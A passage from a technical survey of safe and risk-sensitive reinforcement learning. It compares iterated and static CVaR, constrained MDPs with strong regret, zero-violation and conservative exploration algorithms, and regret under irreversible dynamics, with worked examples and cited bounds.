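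Whole-episode CVaR and iterated CVaR rank the treatments differently if the second treatment is replaced with one that gives every patient an outcome of exactly 0.5. The replacement scores 0.5 on both measures, while the first treatment scores 0.57 on whole-episode CVaR and 0 on iterated CVaR. Choosing by iterated CVaR therefore means using the replacement, which avoids killing one patient in 400 but cures nobody, whereas the first treatment cures 90%.

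### Regret and rarely reached states

The algorithm of Du and colleagues replaces the estimated mean in UCBVI with the estimated CVaR, and uses a bonus of order H/(τ√n) for an action tried n times. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a reset to a fixed start. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

min{ 1/√w, 1/√(τ^(H−1)) } · HS√(HAK)/τ,

up to logarithmic factors. Here w is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy visits any state at any step.

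The first factor does not appear in the bounds for whole-episode CVaR. An ordinary learner can tolerate poor estimates in rare states because those states have little effect on the mean. Under iterated CVaR, each step can multiply a bad state's weight by 1/τ, so after H − 1 steps a state can be weighted at up to 1/τ^(H−1) times its actual probability, while the learner still collects data there only at the actual rate.

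Du and colleagues prove that this difficulty exists, using a chain of states in which only the last offers a meaningful choice. From each state, the learner moves to the next with a small probability μ and otherwise leaves the chain for a better state. (The first state has some extra exits.) Because μ is larger than τ, the worst fraction τ of next states is always the next one in the chain, so the score depends entirely on the choice at the end. With μ = 0.1 and five states, the learner reaches that choice in one episode out of 10,000. Until it learns the right action there, every episode adds to the regret, even if it never reaches the last state.

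Their lower bound for such problems is of order H√(AK/(τw)). For another family of problems it is √(AK/τ^(H−1)), so exponential growth with the length of the episode is unavoidable in the worst case. Here is how the factor that depends on τ compares with the one for whole-episode CVaR:

| Tail level | Steps H | Whole-episode CVaR, 1/√τ | Iterated CVaR, 1/√(τ^(H−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 | 4 |
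| 0.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.5 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | about 720,000 |

These are worst cases. If every policy has at least a 1% chance of visiting each state it can reach, the new factor in the upper bound is at most 10, whatever the tail level and episode length.

A simulator that lets the learner sample transitions from any state removes the exponential growth. Deng and colleagues study discounted MDPs with such a simulator. Their method needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of the best from every state, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the episode length. Their lower bound has 1/τ in place of 1/τ² when τ is small. If the estimates are equally accurate in every state, errors from different steps only add up, however much weight the bad states get. Their rate is better than that of Du and colleagues, but their problem is easier, because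 most of the difficulty of learning iterated CVaR online lies in reaching the states that matter.

A simulator helps less when the learner's objective is entropic risk. It can put the learner in any state, but it can't make the rare failures that dominate entropic risk happen more often. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that, even with a simulator, the number of samples must grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives upper bounds with the same exponential factor as the lower bounds, exp(|λ|/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 for λ = −1 and γ = 0.9. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) finds the same kind of growth for a learner limited to a fixed set of past data.

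For episodic problems, *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) replaces the number of steps in such bounds with the largest return an episode can produce. This improves the bounds considerably when episodes are long and rewards are few.

### Other one-step measures

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He) extends the analysis to all optimized certainty equivalents, each defined by a utility function u. Each step can multiply a bad state's weight by at most the slope of u at the largest possible loss. This slope is 1 for the mean, 1/τ for CVaR and at most 1 + 2ρH for mean-variance. The regret bound contains a factor equal to the square root of the product of the slopes for successive steps. For mean-variance with ρ = 0.5 and H = 10, this factor can be up to about 49,000.

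The lower bound in the same work has no such product. It is of order (H + ρH²/4)√(SAHK) for mean-variance and H√(SAHK/τ) for CVaR. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in the numbers of episodes and actions, but differ by a factor of √S and another that is exponential in H. The hard problems constructed by Du and colleagues show that some exponential growth is unavoidable for CVaR, but whether this is also true for mean-variance remains open.

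Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, require only that the one-step score changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution. Their general bound contains the full product of the proportionality constants over steps instead of its square root, so it is looser for CVaR than the specialised bounds. They also prove the first logarithmic regret bound for dynamic risk. On a fixed MDP, the regret grows as log K divided by the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one, as in a bandit, with a constant that contains the square of the same product.

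These algorithms keep separate estimates for every state, which is impractical when there are very many states. Ruszczyński and Zhang instead describe each state and action by d features and use a one-step risk measure that is easy to estimate. For rewards, the measure is the expected minimum value among N independent draws of the next state. With N = 2, a fair coin flip scores 0.25, so 100 flips score 25. The minimum of N actual draws is an unbiased estimate of this score, a property CVaR lacks. The learner must be able to draw several next states from the same state and action, as a simulator allows. The regret bound is of order d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K, so it too grows exponentially with episode length.

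Part of the difficulty may lie in the proofs. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that regret proofs usually apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to break an episode's loss into one error per step. This technique requires the equation to be linear in the values of the next states, which it isn't when risk is measured with CVaR.

### Learning the worst path

As τ goes to zero, iterated CVaR becomes the lowest return the policy could produce. Du and colleagues show that regret can then stay below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. The learner needs to know only which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities.

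The algorithm plans with the worst next state seen so far for each action. It may overestimate an action until it has seen that action's worst next state, but it never underestimates one. An overestimated action looks attractive, so the learner keeps trying it until the missing state appears. With probability at least 1 − δ, each action in each state adds at most order H · log(SA/δ)/(vp) to the regret. Here p is the probability of the action's rarest next state, and v is the smallest positive probability, across policies, of trying the action in that state during an episode. A matching lower bound shows that the regret bound must depend on v and p.

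If an action leads to disaster once in a thousand tries, the learner will typically try it about a thousand times before discovering the risk by causing the disaster. The constant regret therefore depends on the reset between episodes. The learner also can't tell when it has finished learning, because no finite record rules out an unseen next state.

### Static or dynamic?

Du and colleagues recommend whole-episode CVaR where bad outcomes are costly but not fatal, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage. Their example of the latter is an unmanned helicopter, whose policy should avoid a crash even if its sensors or controls fail at the next step, however well the flight has gone so far. Deng and colleagues add that a static risk measure may let the learner enter a catastrophic state as long as the risk over the whole episode stays acceptable. Xu, Gao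 and He point to economics, where recursive preferences have a long history and an axiomatic foundation.

Moghimi and Ku defend static risk measures, arguing that applying a fixed risk measure at every step often makes policies too conservative and that dynamic measures are hard to interpret. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) likewise names interpretability as the main appeal of static measures. A hospital can explain maximising the average outcome of the 5% of patients who fare worst, but it would struggle to explain a score that changes if doctors check on those patients twice as often.

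Letting the tail level change during the episode can answer the charge of inconsistency. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that, under technical conditions, a policy with the best whole-episode CVaR is then time-consistent. The level changed in this way at state X, where the right level was 0.25 instead of 0.4. The changing levels are hard to derive in advance, but Moghimi and Ku compute them for a policy already learned. In one simulated trading run, the level started at 0.5, fell to 0.17 after the first trade and later rose as high as 0.82.

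Moghimi and Ku also warn against a common shortcut in deep reinforcement learning, which is to estimate the distribution of the future return and take the action with the best CVaR at each step. In general, the resulting policy optimizes neither the static nor the dynamic measure.

Much of the dispute is about whether a plan made at the start should still be followed later. A fund that reports once a year can reasonably judge the year as a whole, but a doctor has to treat the patient's present condition.

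In the state-X example, each episode in which the learner takes the gamble adds 0.05 to its static regret, and each episode in which it takes the certain option adds 0.0625 to its dynamic regret. No learner can therefore keep both regrets sublinear.

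## Can safety violations be counted alongside regret in an MDP?

Unlike static and dynamic risk measures, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm separate from reward, as the max regret for bandits did. Each action produces a reward and a safety cost, and the learner knows the mean of neither. Write V(π) for the expected return of policy π over an episode, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The designer sets a limit α, and the benchmark π⋆ is the policy with the highest return among those with C(π) ≤ α. (A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here.)

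Two totals then describe how the learner did over K episodes:

- the reward regret, Σₖ (V(π⋆) − V(πₖ)),
- the constraint violation, Σₖ (C(πₖ) − α).

### The best policy may have to toss a coin

Suppose a courier robot makes one delivery per episode, and each delivery is equally likely to be urgent or ordinary. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on an urgent delivery and 0.5 on an ordinary one, with a safety cost of 0.4 in either case. Driving slowly has zero reward and zero safety cost. The limit on safety cost is α = 0.3.

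| Policy | Return | Cost | Lost reward | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on urgent deliveries only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 | −0.1 |
| Fast on urgent deliveries, coin toss on ordinary ones | 0.625 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.125 | 0.1 |

The policy in the middle row is the benchmark, and no policy without a coin toss can match it within the limit. This rules out the ordinary Bellman equation, which chooses an action for each state separately. Whether the robot can drive fast on an ordinary delivery without exceeding the limit depends on how it drives on urgent ones. If it always drove slowly on those, it could drive fast on every ordinary delivery and stay within the limit. CVaR violated independence in the same way. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues) points out that the best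 policy in a CMDP is only guaranteed to be best from the start of the episode, not from every later state.

Planning is still easy, because the expected cost is an ordinary sum. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses a standard method whose unknowns are the probabilities q of being in state s and taking action a at step h. Both V and C are linear in q. The only other conditions are that no q is negative and that the probability of being in a state equals the total probability of arriving there. The whole problem is therefore a linear program with SAH unknowns, and unlike CVaR it needs no stock. At step h, the policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to q.

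However, a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still cause harm in some episodes. A CMDP with one state and one step is the bandit of Pacchiano and colleagues, in which the best mixture gave a harmful treatment to one patient in ten.

### How unsafe episodes disappear from the total

Suppose the robot alternates between episodes in which it always drives fast and episodes in which it drives fast only on urgent deliveries. Its violations of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and so on sum to zero. Its reward regret also sums to zero, because the extra reward in the unsafe episodes offsets the loss in the cautious ones. Both totals are zero even though the robot exceeds the limit in every second episode. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation.

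The remedy, as in the linear bandits of Gangrade and Saligrama, is to count only the positive part of each term:

- Σₖ max(0, V(π⋆) − V(πₖ)),
- Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − α).

For the alternating robot, these totals are 0.0625K and 0.05K, or 625 and 500 after 10,000 episodes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call these totals strong regrets. They give the example of a drone, for which an overly cautious flight doesn't make up for an earlier crash.

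Bounding the strong regrets also bounds the MDP version of the max regret, which adds

max( V(π⋆) − V(πₖ), C(πₖ) − α )

in episode k. This is never negative. A policy within the limit can't have a higher return than π⋆, and for a policy above the limit the second entry is positive. The maximum is therefore the larger of the two positive parts, so the max regret is within a factor of two of the sum of the strong regrets, as in a bandit. For the alternating robot it is 0.1125K, the full sum, because only one of the two parts is positive in any episode.

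### Why popular algorithms alternate

A common type of algorithm produces the alternating robot's behaviour. Linear programs become slow when there are many states, so most practical methods multiply the safety cost by a weight and maximise the reward minus this penalty. For a fixed weight this is an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equation works again. After each episode, the algorithm raises the weight if the policy's safety cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

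In the courier example, driving fast on an ordinary delivery is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Below that value, the best policy is to drive fast on every delivery, which exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above it, the robot drives fast only on urgent deliveries, which leaves some of the limit unused, so the penalty falls. At exactly 1.25, both choices are equally good on an ordinary delivery, but nothing makes the robot choose between them with a fair coin toss. The penalty therefore stays near 1.25 while the policy switches back and forth. Changing the penalty in smaller steps doesn't help, because the policy still switches between driving fast on every delivery and driving fast only on urgent ones.

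Efroni and colleagues prove that the signed totals of such methods grow only as √K. Their two algorithms based on linear programming achieve order H²√(S³AK) for both *strong* regrets, up to logarithmic factors. This stronger guarantee follows from optimism. In each episode the algorithm picks the best policy for the most favourable CMDP that fits the data. The benchmark π⋆ stays within the cost limit in this optimistic model, so the chosen policy's estimated return is at least V(π⋆), and its estimated cost is at most α. Any shortfall in reward or excess in cost therefore comes from estimation error in that same episode. These errors are never negative, so caution in one episode can't offset a violation in another.

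Brantley and colleagues define their measures as signed averages, but their proof bounds each episode separately in this way, so it also covers the positive parts. They also extend bandits with knapsacks to MDPs by considering a budget for the whole run, such as a fixed supply of fuel for all K episodes.

The drawback is computing time. One of the linear programs in Efroni and colleagues' work has about S²AH unknowns, which is a billion for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, and the algorithm solves it again in every episode. Replacing the search over plausible transition probabilities with a bonus reduces the number of unknowns to a million but makes the lower-order terms in the regret bound larger.

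### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient price-based algorithm with sublinear strong regret. They add a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small pull on the price towards zero, both with weight w. The reward for randomness makes the robot's behaviour change gradually as the price passes 1.25, so at some price it now drives fast on about half of ordinary deliveries. The pull on the price makes the process settle there.

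The damping introduces a bias. In the courier example with w = 0.01, the robot settles at driving fast on about 56% of ordinary deliveries and exceeds the limit by 0.012 in every episode. To make the bias vanish, w must shrink as K grows, but with weaker damping the process settles more slowly. The resulting bound on both strong regrets is of order K^0.93. At that rate, cutting the average violation tenfold takes about a hundred trillion times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times as many at rate √K.

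Müller and colleagues also tested the algorithm in a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which they made reward and safety conflict. The undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the damped one approached a safe policy. The undamped algorithm still looked better by the signed measures. The damped algorithm used settings found by trial and error, because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit.

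The slow rate is avoidable. Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach order √K for both strong regrets without linear programming. They update the policy with a method designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes, and use confidence bounds to set the penalty for violations.

A bound on strong violation, unlike a bound on the signed total, limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If strong violation is at most √K over K episodes, then at most √K/ε episodes exceed the safety limit by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, this allows 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes and 10,000 of the first million, so the maximum share falls from 10% to 1%.

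### What it takes to stay within the limit from the start

As in bandits, zero violation requires prior knowledge, usually in the form of a policy that the designer knows to be safe.

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner has a known safe policy and knows the transition probabilities. A Mars rover, for example, may have a good model of its own movement but not of which places are hazardous. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, works in one continuous run and limits the long-run average cost per step. In phase k, the learner follows the safe policy for h steps. It then uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and follows that policy for (k − 1)h steps.

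With high probability, every policy that C-UCRL uses satisfies the constraint, and the algorithm's reward regret after T steps is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The limited use of the safe policy roughly explains the exponent. Because the phases keep getting longer, the safe policy runs for only about √(2hT) steps in total, or 14,000 in a million if h = 100, and these may be the only steps that test some of the actions. After t steps, the learner then has on the order of √t observations of such an action, which leaves an error of order t^(−1/4). Over T steps, these errors add up to order T^(3/4).

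The safety guarantee applies to each policy's long-run average, so a policy that starts in an unfavourable state may exceed the limit for a while before its average settles. Zheng and Ratliff also leave open how to guarantee that the first linear program has a solution.

In 2021 Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, removed the need to know the transition probabilities and brought the regret down to order √K. Their learner starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below α:

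1. Play the safe policy until the data show, even by a pessimistic estimate, that its cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and α.
2. From then on, consider all policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most α.
3. Among them, play the one with the highest optimistic return.

With high probability no episode's policy exceeds the limit, and the reward regret is at most of order

H³√(S³AK)/(α − c₀).

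The margin α − c₀ appears because the pessimistic estimates may exclude the benchmark policy. If they add ε to every policy's cost, a mixture that plays the known safe policy with probability x and the benchmark otherwise has an estimated cost of (1 − x)α + xc₀ + ε. This is within the limit α only if x is at least ε/(α − c₀). For the courier robot with ε = 0.03, a safe policy that always drives slowly has c₀ = 0, so x must be at least 10%. If the safe policy's cost were 0.24, x would have to be at least 50%. A smaller margin therefore slows learning, as in the bandit setting of Pacchiano and colleagues.

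Step 1 can also take a long time. The bound on its length is of order H⁴S³A/(α − c₀)² for margins up to 1. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, the bound is 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this dependence on the margin by having the learner search for a safe policy with a larger margin while keeping every episode within the limit.

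Liu and colleagues also give a primal-dual algorithm for a learner that knows the value c₀ but not a policy that achieves it. The algorithm tightens the limit by an amount of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and keeps the total violation below a constant however long the run lasts. This total is the signed one, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, and the alternating robot would satisfy it with a constant of zero.

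Tightening the limit is a general way to eliminate small violations. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has the learner plan with a slightly loosened limit when small violations are acceptable and a tightened limit when none are. Tightening loses reward in every episode. For example, when the courier robot plans with a limit of 0.28 instead of 0.3, it can drive fast on only 40% of ordinary deliveries and loses 0.025 in reward per episode. The adjustment is fixed in advance, so a longer run needs a smaller adjustment to keep regret sublinear.

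### Safety at every step

When the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, a step below the per-step limit can still offset a step above it in the same episode. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per step, or 1 for an episode of two steps. One episode has costs of 0.9 and 0.3, and the next has costs of 0.7 and 0.1. The signed violation over both episodes is 0, and the strong violation is 0.2. Adding up the excess over 0.5 at each step gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

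*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses this strictest count. Each state s has a cost c(s), and every visit adds max(0, c(s) − α) to the violation. The benchmark is the best policy that never enters a state with a cost above α.

Such a policy has to look ahead. Suppose a car can take a main road or an icy shortcut. The shortcut itself is harmless, but whatever the driver does on it, there is a small chance of a crash at the next step. By then it is too late to choose safety, so the car must avoid the shortcut as well as the crash. Xiong and colleagues find all such states by working backwards:

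1. At the last step, mark every state whose cost exceeds α.
2. One step earlier, keep these marks and also mark every state in which each action has at least one marked state among its possible next states.
3. Repeat until the first step.

An action is safe if none of its possible next states is marked. The junction before the shortcut stays unmarked because the driver can take the main road instead. If the main road were closed, the procedure would mark the junction too. A safe policy exists only if the starting state is unmarked.

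The step-wise rule considers only whether a transition is possible, not how probable it is. It forbids a shortcut with even a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, whereas a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of crashes would permit a shortcut with a 1% risk. If every action carries some tiny risk of disaster, no policy satisfies the rule.

The algorithm, SUCBVI, needs no safe policy to start with. It treats each transition as impossible until observed and each state as safe until the data show otherwise. It then applies the marking procedure to its estimates, and plans using only the actions that still look safe. Over T = HK steps, the violation is of order √(ST) and the reward regret is of order √(H³SAT), up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of violation in the worst case.

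On a fixed MDP, the total violation can even stay below a constant. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the total is at most of order S/g + S²AH². The first term covers the visits needed to recognise unsafe states. The second covers the S²AH possible transitions, each of which can add up to H to the violation the first time it occurs. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the second term is 40,000. The learner therefore eventually stops entering unsafe states, but only after discovering the dangers by encountering them.

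### Staying close to a baseline policy

A company may already have a policy that works and want to improve it without a costly period of experiments. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the requirement of conservative bandits to MDPs. With episodes, the extension is direct. After every episode k, the policies played so far must satisfy

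V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − β) · k · V(π_b),

where π_b is the baseline policy and β is the share of its return that the company can accept losing.

This total is signed so that good episodes build up a reserve to offset losses from the learner's experiments. Efroni and colleagues describe conservative exploration as a special case of a CMDP, and say that algorithms for it perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

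Without resets, the right requirement is less obvious, and Garcelon and colleagues consider four versions:

- **Long-run averages.** The learner could compare the average rewards that its policies and the baseline would reach in the long run. But a policy that runs only briefly may earn much less than its long-run average.
- **Actual rewards.** Even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck, so no learner could guarantee this. Allowing for luck would take a tolerance that grows as √t.
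- **Expected rewards of the whole learning process.** The learner sees only one run of itself, so it can't estimate what it would earn on average over many runs.
- **Expected rewards of the policies actually chosen.** This takes the sequence of policies as given and averages only over the randomness of the environment. The learner can check it from data, and Garcelon and colleagues adopt it.

The harder problem in an MDP is that playing the baseline may no longer rebuild the reserve, because the learner may have moved to a state that the baseline would never have reached. In a bandit, the default arm has the same mean reward whatever the learner did before. Take the earlier example, in which *grab* gives a reward of 0.8 and leads to a state that gives 0.1 per step forever, while *wait* gives 0.3 and leads to a state that gives 0.9 per step. If the baseline waits and β = 0.1, a learner that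 grabs has 0.8 after one step and needs only 0.27. After two steps it has 0.9 and needs 1.08. From then on it falls another 0.71 behind at every step, even if it follows the baseline.

Garcelon and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, under every policy, the learner eventually gets from any state to any other. At the start of each phase, their algorithm, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy and uses pessimistic estimates to check whether it meets the requirement. If the policy fails, the learner plays the baseline for that phase. With high probability the requirement always holds, and regret grows as √T. In one respect, playing the baseline is less wasteful in an MDP than in a bandit, because the data it produces also help to evaluate other policies.

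### How many unsafe trials does it take to detect danger?

Ordinary regret generally keeps growing, but finding out what is dangerous can be a finite task. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) measures this task by *exposure*, the number of times the learner picks an unsafe option, whether or not damage follows.

In the simplest case, a safe arm never causes damage, and an unsafe arm a causes damage with probability μ(a) > 0 at each pull. The learner tries the arms and permanently drops any arm that causes damage. It never drops a safe arm, and it takes 1/μ(a) pulls on average to detect an unsafe one. The expected number of pulls of unsafe arms is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ(a) over those arms, however long the run lasts.

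For example, two unsafe arms with damage probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 give an expected exposure of at most 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. Each arm causes damage only once, so the one with the lower probability takes longer to find but does no more harm. If the other eight of the learner's ten arms are safe and it picks at random among the arms that remain, Castellano and colleagues' bound on the expected time to find both unsafe arms is about 10,800 rounds.

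The task is harder when some damage is acceptable, so that an arm is unsafe only if its damage probability exceeds a level above zero. A single accident then doesn't prove that an arm is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that keeps a running score of the evidence that an arm is unsafe and drops the arm once the score is high enough. The test still drops every unsafe arm after a finite expected number of pulls, but it also drops each safe arm with some small probability. Reducing that probability takes more pulls of the unsafe arms, and the test may not reliably classify arms just below the acceptable level.

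This explains how exposure can stay finite even though the number of unsafe pulls grew as log T in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, which never permanently dropped an arm. A learner that permanently drops the best safe arm with any fixed positive probability has expected regret that grows linearly.

For MDPs, Castellano and colleagues consider constraints that must hold with probability one. They split the value of an action into a reward part and a barrier, which shows whether the action can be part of any safe policy, so the learner can work out what is safe without considering rewards. Their algorithm finds all unsafe state-action pairs in a finite expected number of steps. But damage may occur several steps after the action that led to it, and the longer the delay, the more the learner is exposed to damage before it can identify the action. In their simulations, learning the barrier first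 helped the learner with a later navigation task because it had fewer actions left to consider.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Two works from 2026 use a known safe policy as a fallback while the learner looks for something better.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) studies tasks in which the learner must reach a goal and should avoid unsafe states on the way. Each episode ends at the goal, and the probability of entering an unsafe state before then must be at most α. This is a CMDP in which the cost is 1 for the first entry into an unsafe state and 0 for later entries. In each episode, the algorithm adds a safety allowance to its estimate of the risk and looks for the best policy that stays within α. If there is none, it plays the safe policy. With high probability, every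 episode's policy meets the constraint.

The basic version has regret of order √K/(α − c₀), where c₀ is now the safe policy's probability of entering an unsafe state. Mazumdar and colleagues then add a reward for randomness, as Müller and colleagues did, and state a regret bound of order √K without the factor 1/(α − c₀).

That bound can't hold for every K, because the randomness reward doesn't change which policies pass the safety check. If the safe policy already has the lowest risk, no policy passes until the allowance has shrunk to about the margin, α − c₀, which takes on the order of 1/(α − c₀)² episodes. With a margin of 0.001, that is about a million episodes, and in each the learner loses the full difference between the safe policy and the best one. The margin can therefore drop out of the bound only for much longer runs. The simulation doesn't test this, because its margin was 0.384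 (a limit of 0.5 minus the safe policy's risk of 0.116). The version with randomness did have lower regret in the simulation, and it varied much less from episode to episode.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, switch to the fallback during an episode instead of before it. Their algorithm, SOOPER, takes a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. At each step, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the learner's preferred action and then following the cautious policy. If that estimate plus the cost so far is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.6, an action with an estimated further cost of 0.3 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 0.5 is not. The cost so far plays the same role here as the stock did for CVaR.

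The learner trains in a model of the environment where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still collect, so it learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely collect more on its own. Because this training problem has no constraint, any standard algorithm can solve it.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. They also bound the total reward regret over N episodes by order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment's dynamics. Γ grows with N, and the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires fairly smooth dynamics. The proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy has an expected future cost no higher than that of the best safe policy, so a policy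 that is safe on its usual route but not after an unusual manoeuvre wouldn't qualify.

SOOPER was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Starting from a cautious policy trained in a simulator, it roughly doubled its reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training in experiments with five random seeds. The practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement between several neural networks, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The car also returned to a starting position after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn safely from a single run without resets.

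## What happens to regret when a mistake cannot be undone?

In a single run without resets, one early action can cost more than all later learning can recover.

### Heaven or Hell

The simplest example has two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to a state with a reward of 0 forever. The learner knows this, but not which action is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) credits the example to Marcus Hutter, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

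The first action decides everything, and the learner has no data when it takes it. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is

- (1 − p)T if action 1 leads to Heaven,
- pT if action 1 leads to Hell.

The expected regrets in the two environments add up to T, so every learner has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of them. Choosing by coin toss gives exactly T/2 in both. Adding a waiting action that gives a reward of 0.5 and no information doesn't help, because waiting also adds 0.5 to the regret at each step.

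Changing the safety value function v does not lower the regret. Every reward here is certain, and the mean, CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance of a certain reward all equal the reward itself, so each step in Hell adds 1 to the regret under all four. If v is applied to the learner's whole return, which also depends on its random first guess, risk-averse measures give a worse result. In one of the environments the learner goes to Hell with probability at least 1/2, so the CVaR of its return at τ = 0.5 is 0 and its regret is T. Counting harm separately doesn't help either. If each step in Hell has a safety cost of 1 and the limit is 0, the expected violation is at least T/2 in one of the environments.

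This result can't occur in a bandit. If the two actions were arms, a wrong first pull would give a reward of 0, the learner would switch, and its total regret would be 1. The gambler's ruin was an exception only because the budget made that bandit a small MDP. The result can't occur in an MDP with episodes either, because a wrong first action loses at most the reward from the H steps of one episode.

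*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an episodic example with more actions. Only one of d − 1 actions in the first state is valid, and any other sends the learner to a "cemetery" state, where it earns no reward until the episode resets. For some choice of the valid action, the expected regret after K episodes is at least (H/4) · min{K, d − 1}. With ten actions and H = 100, this lower bound is 250 from the tenth episode on. A learner that tries the actions in turn loses at most 900 in total, however many episodes there are.

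### How a finite diameter keeps Hell out

For runs without resets, regret theory usually assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how fast it can do so by the diameter of the MDP:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over policies of E[number of steps from s to s′].

An MDP with a finite diameter D is called communicating. The learner can return from a bad part of such an MDP in at most D steps on average, so T · g⋆ remains a sensible benchmark wherever the learner ends up.

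Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases:

1. Find all MDPs that are plausible given the data so far.
2. Choose the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of them.
3. Follow it until the number of times the learner has taken some action in some state has doubled. Then start a new phase.

With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against T · g⋆ is at most

34 · DS · √(AT log(T/δ))

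for S states and A actions. No algorithm can do better than 0.015 · √(DSAT) in the worst case.

In Heaven or Hell, the diameter D is infinite, so the upper bound on regret guarantees nothing. The bound can be very weak even when D is finite. With ten states, four actions and 95% confidence, it falls below T, and so becomes informative, only after about 1.1 billion steps when D is 10 and about 15 trillion steps when D is 1,000. A Hell with an exit can be almost as bad as one without. If the exit opens with probability one in a million at each step, a learner in Hell has only a 1% chance of leaving within 10,000 steps.

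Later work improved the dependence on D. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a regret bound of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to. On a fixed communicating MDP, the best possible regret grows only logarithmically in T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds the constant in front of log T by 16 · SA · D³/Δ², where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best policies and the next best.

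*REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with the span, a smaller quantity equal to the largest difference v(s) − v(s′) between the values of two states in the Bellman equation for long-run average reward. It also allows states that no policy can keep returning to, but it still rules out Heaven or Hell, where the learner can enter either of two states and can never leave the one it enters.

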